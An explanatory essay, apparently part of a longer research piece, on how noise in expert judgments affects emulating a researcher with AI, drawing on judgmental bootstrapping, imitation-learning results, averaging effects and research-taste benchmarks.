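Goldberg tested the method with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had seen 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scales that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit these formulas, so he could later use the diagnoses to compare the formulas' accuracy with the psychologists'.

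| Source of the judgments | Correlation with actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.43 |

The formula did better than the psychologist it came from in 86% of cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

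Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction add random error, which can only make the judgments less accurate, while a formula treats the same results the same way every time. If the researcher's noise is unrelated to a proposal's true quality, her single scores will correlate with that quality √0.80, or 0.89, times as strongly as her stable judgments do, so removing the noise would raise the correlation by about 12%. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, the correlation rose by about 11%, from 0.28 to 0.31.

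The similarity is partly luck, because a weighted sum removes both noise and any habit that depends on how the scales combine. Goldberg found that the psychologists' departures from their formulas were slightly informative, correlating at 0.08 with the part of the diagnoses that a weighted sum couldn't predict. An emulation that also learned those habits, but not the noise, should do slightly better than the formula.

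Later research makes the advantage look less certain for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks. The formulas were more accurate than the people they modeled in 42 tasks, and their correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher on average. But the average gain was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.10 for the experts. For meteorologists forecasting temperature and rain, the formulas made no difference. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the estimated overall gain to 0.23 in a subset of the studies.

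*Determinants of linear judgment* reports a larger gap, with average correlations of 0.64 for the formulas and 0.55 for the people. But about four-fifths of its 259 sets of results came from laboratory experiments. The formulas' advantage was also smaller when the people were more expert, and when people had to work out the facts themselves instead of receiving them from the investigator. Both conditions apply to a researcher reading a proposal, so she might gain less than these averages suggest.

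It is also unclear how much of the formulas' success comes from the expert. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that even formulas that weight every fact equally predict numerical outcomes, such as students' grades, better than clinicians' intuition does. If so, a formula can succeed without capturing how much weight a particular expert gives each fact. The bootstrapping results are stronger evidence for consistency than for copying one person closely.

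If good data on past outcomes exist, it is better to learn from them than from an expert. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* recommends fitting formulas to experts when such data are missing or poor, and when the experts' judgments are unreliable but have some validity. Choosing research projects often fits that description, because it can take years to find out whether a project was worth doing.

### When the usual answer is wrong

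Language models and similar systems can leave out noise by always giving the answer to which they assign the highest probability. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can make an imitator better than the expert it learned from. In the paper's simplest case, the expert usually gives a correct answer but sometimes picks one at random. An imitator that copies the expert's full distribution of answers will be exactly as accurate as the expert, while one that gives only the most likely answer will be more accurate.

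They also trained models on chess games between players with ratings up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the models almost always chose the most likely move, the 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not outperform the players it had learned from. Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. However, each model had learned from many players, so choosing the most likely move could cancel out one player's bad habits as well as random slips. An emulation of a single person has no other players' moves to offset that person's habits.

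The proof also depends on the expert's errors being random. If the expert's usual answer to a question is wrong, an emulation without noise will get that question wrong every time. Suppose an expert judges 100 cases, with a 90% chance of being right on each of the first 80 and a 30% chance on each of the other 20. The expert will get 72 + 6 = 78 right on average. An emulation that always gives the expert's usual answer will get 80 right, because it gains eight correct answers on the first 80 cases and loses six on the other 20.

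For fingerprint examiners, the benefit might be larger, because they repeated only 30% of their wrong exclusions.

### Many copies of one mistake

If every copy of an emulation has the same blind spot, running more copies won't correct it.

Suppose each expert's score for a proposal differs from its true quality by a lasting personal error and by occasion noise. Both have a standard deviation of 1 point, and different experts' errors are independent. When n experts each give one score, averaging reduces both kinds of error, and the average has an error variance of (1 + 1) / n. When n copies of one expert score the proposal, they all share the lasting error, so averaging reduces only the noise. The average then has an error variance of 1 + 1/n if each copy has its own noise, and 1 if the copies have none.

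| Judges | Typical error with 1 | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different experts | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one expert, each with its own noise | 1.41 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Copies of one expert, without noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging 100 noisy copies of one expert gives almost the same result as asking one noise-free copy. The average of three different experts is more accurate than the average of any number of copies. Averaging experts won't remove a bias that the whole profession shares, though.

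Goldberg's results fit this pattern. The average of all 29 psychologists' judgments was more accurate than the typical formula because averaging cancelled some of their personal errors as well as their noise. Fitting a formula to the average did not improve accuracy further.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and had randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on 100 of these experts got more than 80% of the facts right when it gave its likeliest answers. When it sampled from its whole range of answers, it was only about as accurate as a single expert. Taking the likeliest answers works because each expert was wrong in a different way. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, and copies of the same person share all of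 them.

Noise can still help if only one copy needs to get the right answer. Suppose a proof contains a flaw that the researcher would notice on 40% of occasions. She usually misses it, so copies without noise will all miss it. If five copies each have independent noise, there is a 92% chance that at least one will notice it.

But someone then has to take that one copy seriously. If the five copies vote, a majority will find the flaw only 32% of the time, less often than the researcher would alone. And if she thinks she sees a flaw in a sound proof 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five copies will raise a false alarm. Noise can't help with a flaw she would never notice, so for that it would be better to emulate several researchers with different blind spots.

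### Noise as a way of exploring

Noise might also help the researcher find good projects that she underrates. Her top five proposals vary from one occasion to the next, so she sometimes picks one that would usually rank just below them. If it turns out well, she may learn that she was judging that kind of work too harshly. An emulation without noise would never learn this because it would pick the same five every time.

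Some of the variation in people's choices may be deliberate, as it seemed to be for many of the students who chose between lotteries. An emulation without that variation would leave out part of how the person makes decisions.

However, occasion noise is an inefficient way to explore. It affects excellent and hopeless proposals as well as borderline ones, and it may cause her to reject something she would usually love. Someone using an emulation could instead fund the four proposals it ranks highest and pick a fifth at random from the next ten. This would fund some borderline work without adding errors to every score.

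### Floor, pass mark or feature

The within-person spread can be useful even if the argument for the band fails. It can serve as a floor for single answers. A mismatch smaller than the floor means nothing, because the researcher's own noise could easily explain it. This holds whether or not she would stand by every answer she might have given, as long as nobody knows which of her scores came from an off day. The floor doesn't apply to a difference that persists across many proposals.

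Using the spread as a pass mark requires a further argument, most plausibly one about equal treatment. If a funder would act on whatever score she happened to give that day, it seems unfair to demand more from a substitute. This is reasonable for one emulation that makes occasional decisions, provided the investigator also tests for severe failures and consistent shifts. It is much less convincing for thousands of copies, because they could all make the same mistake, whereas her mistakes vary from one occasion to another.

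Reproducing the spread in her judgments makes most sense when the aim is to predict what she will do. For example, a charity might want to know how often she would recommend a borderline proposal. An emulation also needs her noise if it has to be indistinguishable from her.

For choosing projects or giving advice, the bootstrapping evidence favours leaving the noise out, although the benefit may be small for experts. Developers may not need separate systems for prediction and advice. An emulation that has learned how often the person would give each answer can sample from those answers to predict her behaviour, and report her stable judgment when people want her advice.

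## Research problems the person has never worked on

People want an emulated researcher mostly to work on problems that nobody has solved, and only in small part to score proposals. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, proposed predicting where a researcher would be a year into a project. Nothing in her archive shows how much where she ended up would differ if she did that year twice.

### The missing retest

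A pathologist can read the same slide twice because she forgets it in between. A researcher who has spent six months on a proof will remember how it goes, and by the time she has forgotten the details she will have learned a lot of other things. If an investigator asked her to start again, she might reuse the method that worked, which would make her two attempts look too similar, or try a different one out of curiosity, which would make them look too different.

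The investigator could give her a second, similar problem instead, but then any difference between the problems would look like a difference in her. It might work better to have her write a one-page plan for a problem before she starts on it, and another a few months later without rereading the first. She would still remember some of the first plan, especially if she had liked the idea.

An emulation doesn't have this difficulty, because its developers can restart it from the same state as often as they like, and it won't remember earlier attempts. But individual equivalence divides by the researcher's variance, which the developers don't know for a new problem.

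### Same conclusion, same method or same wording

Even with two fresh attempts, the investigator would have to decide how to compare them, because we can't subtract one plan from another as we can with scores.

Suppose the researcher twice plans a study of whether a language model conceals information, and both times concludes that the study is worth doing. In the first plan, she looks for signs of concealment in the model's internal activity. In the second, she trains the model to answer honestly and checks what changes. The two plans may not share a single sentence. Her within-person spread is zero if the investigator compares her conclusions, but about as large as possible if the comparison is of methods or wording.

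The same problem comes up when investigators compare AI systems with a whole research field. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read a field's literature through 2025 and wrote over 90,000 research proposals, which the investigators compared with the papers the field published in 2026. The agents fell well short, mainly in turning the field's research directions into the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. They did better at finding the directions themselves, so a test that looked only at directions would have made them seem closer to the field.

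A poor choice of measure can also make raters seem to disagree when they hardly do. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) had experts rate critiques of arguments on topics such as ethics and AI safety. The raters gave separate scores from 0 to 1 for how central the attacked point was and how strongly the critique attacked it. For one critique of an argument about voting systems, Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another rater gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly the same, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues compare the products because it was often unclear whether a critique made a weak attack on a central point or a strong attack on a minor one.

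Research on translation offers a more detailed measure. Cardona Guerra (2022) had 19 trainee translators work on the same text, then identified and counted their choices. An investigator could compare research plans similarly by listing the decisions in each one, such as which model to study and what to compare it with, and counting how many match. Someone would still have to judge when two decisions match, and should do so before seeing the emulation's results.

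### People who redo open-ended work

There is much less evidence about people redoing open-ended work than about people rereading slides. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's experiment, software professionals repeated their estimates of how long program changes would take, but they didn't write the same program twice.

Gile's *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting* offers a closer comparison. Ten professionals interpreted the same speech twice, translating aloud as they listened. The second attempt should have been easier because they had already heard the speech, but they made some new errors and omissions in segments they had interpreted correctly the first time. Gile attributes this to interpreters working close to the limit of their mental capacity, where a small disturbance can cause a mistake even in an easy segment.

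This shows that skilled people can vary when they repeat a complex task, but an interpreter has to keep up with a speaker and can't go back. A researcher can reread her argument the next day and correct it, so she may make fewer slips of this kind. But she also has far more freedom than an interpreter, whose words are mostly determined by the speech.

In *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, Resnick (1961) asked people to pick the sentences that best represented an article. They agreed with themselves and with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Resnick suggests that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. If so, someone who picks a different set the second time hasn't necessarily made a mistake or changed their mind about what the article says.

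In the companion paper, *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961) found that people's selections varied considerably more than those of automatic methods based on frequent words. The automatic methods agreed closely with one another but very little with people, so consistency alone did not show that a method had captured how people choose.

### Spread over a chain of decisions

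A research project involves many choices, and small chances of reversing each one add up. Suppose a project takes ten independent choices and the researcher would repeat each of them 90% of the time. The chance that she would repeat all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance of repeating each choice | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices | 50 choices |
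|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.001% |

If she makes ten independent choices and repeats them 90% of the time on average, she will repeat the whole path at most 35% of the time. If she were certain about eight of them and tossed a coin for the other two, the average would still be 90%, but she would repeat the whole path only 25% of the time.

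Real choices depend on each other, which can make the spread larger or smaller. If a different choice leads her to a different problem, none of her later choices will be comparable, and her two attempts would share an average of only 5.9 of the ten choices instead of nine. But if all ten choices depended on a single thing, such as which paper she had read that morning, she might repeat all of them or none, and the whole path could recur 90% of the time. Different paths can also lead to the same result, so her conclusions may vary much less than her methods.

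If each choice has two options and she repeats it 90% of the time, she makes her usual choice about 94.7% of the time. A system that always made her usual choices would reach the prediction ceiling, matching all ten choices in one of her attempts 58% of the time, compared with 35% for her own second attempt. The system's possible advantage therefore grows with the length of the chain, at least when she has a clear usual choice at each step.

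However, if the emulation has learned the wrong usual choice at just one of the ten steps, the chance of a complete match falls from 58% to about 3%.

### When a colleague is just as close

On a new problem, the researcher's two attempts might differ from each other as much as her attempt differs from a colleague's. The tolerance band would then no longer distinguish her from the colleague.

Whether this happens depends partly on the measure. Suppose the researcher would repeat each of her own choices 90% of the time, and a colleague would match each one 80% of the time. Over 50 choices, she would repeat her exact path about once in 200 attempts, and the colleague would match it about once in 70,000. Both would nearly always differ from her first attempt, so an investigator would learn almost nothing from comparing whole paths.

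Counting the choices they share works better. Over ten choices, she would match nine of her own on average and the colleague would match eight. If the matches are all independent, the colleague has about a 38% chance of doing at least as well as she does on one such problem. Over ten problems, with 100 choices in all, that chance falls to about 3%. A long chain of choices therefore helps identify her, provided the choices remain comparable.

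Comparing only conclusions can fail for the opposite reason. If nearly every expert would call a study worthwhile, the colleague will match her conclusion about as often as she repeats it herself. A useful measure must be detailed enough for colleagues to differ, but not so detailed that she never matches herself.

### Estimating the spread from other experts

When the researcher can't attempt a problem twice, several experts could each attempt it instead. Their disagreement might show how much her own answers would vary, since radiologists were more likely to reverse their decisions on cases that divided their colleagues.

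For a yes-or-no question, let P be the average chance that an expert says yes, and let V be the variance of that chance between experts. Two experts picked at random will disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), while

average chance that an expert reverses = 2P(1 − P) − 2V

If P is 0.7, two experts will disagree 42% of the time. If the experts are all alike, V is 0, and each will also reverse 42% of the time. If their individual chances of saying yes have a standard deviation of 0.3, V is 0.09 and the average chance of a reversal is 24%. Disagreement between experts is therefore an upper limit on how often they contradict themselves on average, though any one expert might exceed it by being completely undecided and reversing half the time.

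This limit can be far too high. Experts disagreed with themselves about 82% as often as with each other on breast biopsies with atypia, but only about 25% as often on brain scans. If experts disagree with each other about a new problem 40% of the time, these ratios imply that they disagree with themselves 10% to 33% of the time.

A small panel adds more uncertainty. If four out of five experts recommend an approach, the 95% confidence interval for P runs from about 28% to 99%. Even if the experts were all alike, the chance of a reversal could be anywhere from about 1% to 50%. A larger panel would help, but few organisations will pay 50 experts to plan the same project.

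Using the panel's disagreement as the tolerance band would also let a typical colleague pass as the researcher automatically. One remedy is to measure, on judgments she can repeat, how often she disagrees with herself relative to how often she disagrees with colleagues. If she disagrees with herself half as often as with colleagues when scoring proposals, and they disagree with her about a new problem 30% of the time, she might disagree with herself about it roughly 15% of the time. But the ratio may not carry over, because her views on an unfamiliar problem are probably less settled.

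Disagreement between experts seems more useful for ranking problems than for setting a tolerance band. It could indicate which new problems she is most likely to waver on, though not by how much. Translation researchers similarly suggest that a passage is difficult if translators render it in many different ways, an idea González Fernández (2023) set out to test in *What do rendering options tell us about the translating mind?*. The evidence linking disagreement to reversals comes from yes-or-no readings of medical images, and Litvinova and colleagues warn in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* that it may not apply to other fields.

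### Testing narrow judgments

Instead of repeating whole projects, an investigator could also test a smaller judgment, such as which of two proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and an AI model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

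That 77% measures agreement between different researchers, not their consistency with themselves. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers assigned to each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. To make the test, Baig and colleagues selected pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a scale from 1 to 5, with strong confidence in both scores, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

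They then compared each answer with the scores of researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with the first researcher. Most pairs combined proposals from different groups, which often had different raters. For those pairs they drew a score for each proposal separately, so the "second opinion" could come from two people. After they dropped ties, the second opinion agreed with the first on 77% of 85 pairs.

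This estimate depends on how they chose the pairs of proposals. They limited how often each proposal could appear, and other ways of applying the limit gave figures from 70% to 82%. Agreement was much lower before they selected the clearest preferences. The table shows how often researchers agreed about two proposals from the same group.

| First researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
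|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, two researchers agreed about half the time, as they would by chance. This doesn't show how often each researcher would agree with themselves if asked again. If each would repeat 85% of their own preferences, they have strong individual tastes, and there is a lot for an emulation to learn. If each would repeat only 55%, most of the preferences are noise and there is little to emulate.

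The reasons the researchers disagreed suggest that their preferences were not mostly noise. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. The same person might well read it differently on another day. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Those differences are more likely to last.

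Each researcher scored the proposals twice, but this was not a test-retest study because the discussion in between gave them new information and arguments. A changed score could therefore be a correction.

A proper retest would be fairly easy to add, because the proposals are only 200 to 250 words long and resemble one another. Some months later, an investigator could hide them among new ones and ask the researcher to score them again, with no discussion. If the researcher repeated 85% of 92 preferences, that figure would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and somewhat more because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

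The retest should include close pairs as well as clear ones, because a band from the clear pairs would be far too strict for the close ones. The researcher with 50 proposals would repeat 79.5% of her preferences on randomly chosen pairs, about 92% on pairs she had first scored at least two points apart on her scale from 0 to 10, and 58% on pairs she had first scored less than a point apart.

In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), a crowd repeated such judgments, comparing 500 pairs of short arguments again a few months after the first round. The investigators didn't track individuals, so this tests only whether the crowd as a whole is consistent. Scores for single arguments predicted the winner of a direct comparison only 75% of the time, or 84% when the scores were more than half a point apart. Someone who wants to know which of two proposals the researcher prefers should therefore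 ask her directly, as well as comparing her scores.

Cooper and colleagues come closer to repeating one person's judgments. Cooper rated 52 critiques and later double-checked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. After a long discussion, all the raters revised their scores. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by a mean of 0.123 on the study's measure, and her checked ratings by 0.077. She knew she was checking her own work and could consult ratings from language models, so this was not a blind retest. But it suggests that a person would change a good deal of a quick first judgment on a second look, even without advice from colleagues.

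The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study also worked quickly. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. A researcher deciding how to spend the next year would take longer. She would probably misread less, but she would also have time to consider more questions, and she could change her mind about any of them.

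### From narrow judgments to whole projects

An emulation could choose between proposals as the researcher does and still be unable to think of a good one. It might also match her choices by relying on shallow clues. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, only some improved. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher liked. Such a rule might work for familiar techniques but wouldn't help with a new one.

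Narrow tests could cover more of a project if the investigator took them from points within it. For example, the investigator could take a colleague's unpublished project up to the point where the first experiment has failed, and ask the researcher which of two experiments she would run next. She hasn't worked on the problem, so she doesn't know the answer, and the investigator could ask her again months later, with the question mixed in among many others. This would measure how often she agrees with herself on single steps, from which the investigator could estimate how quickly two attempts at the project would diverge.

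But an emulation may make choices that neither she nor her colleagues would make. After a few of these, it will face decisions that appear in nobody's records. The investigator could stop it there, show her its notes and ask what she would do next, then ask again some months later. Comparing her answers would show how much she varies in the situations the emulation reaches, although she might reply that she would never have made the earlier choices.
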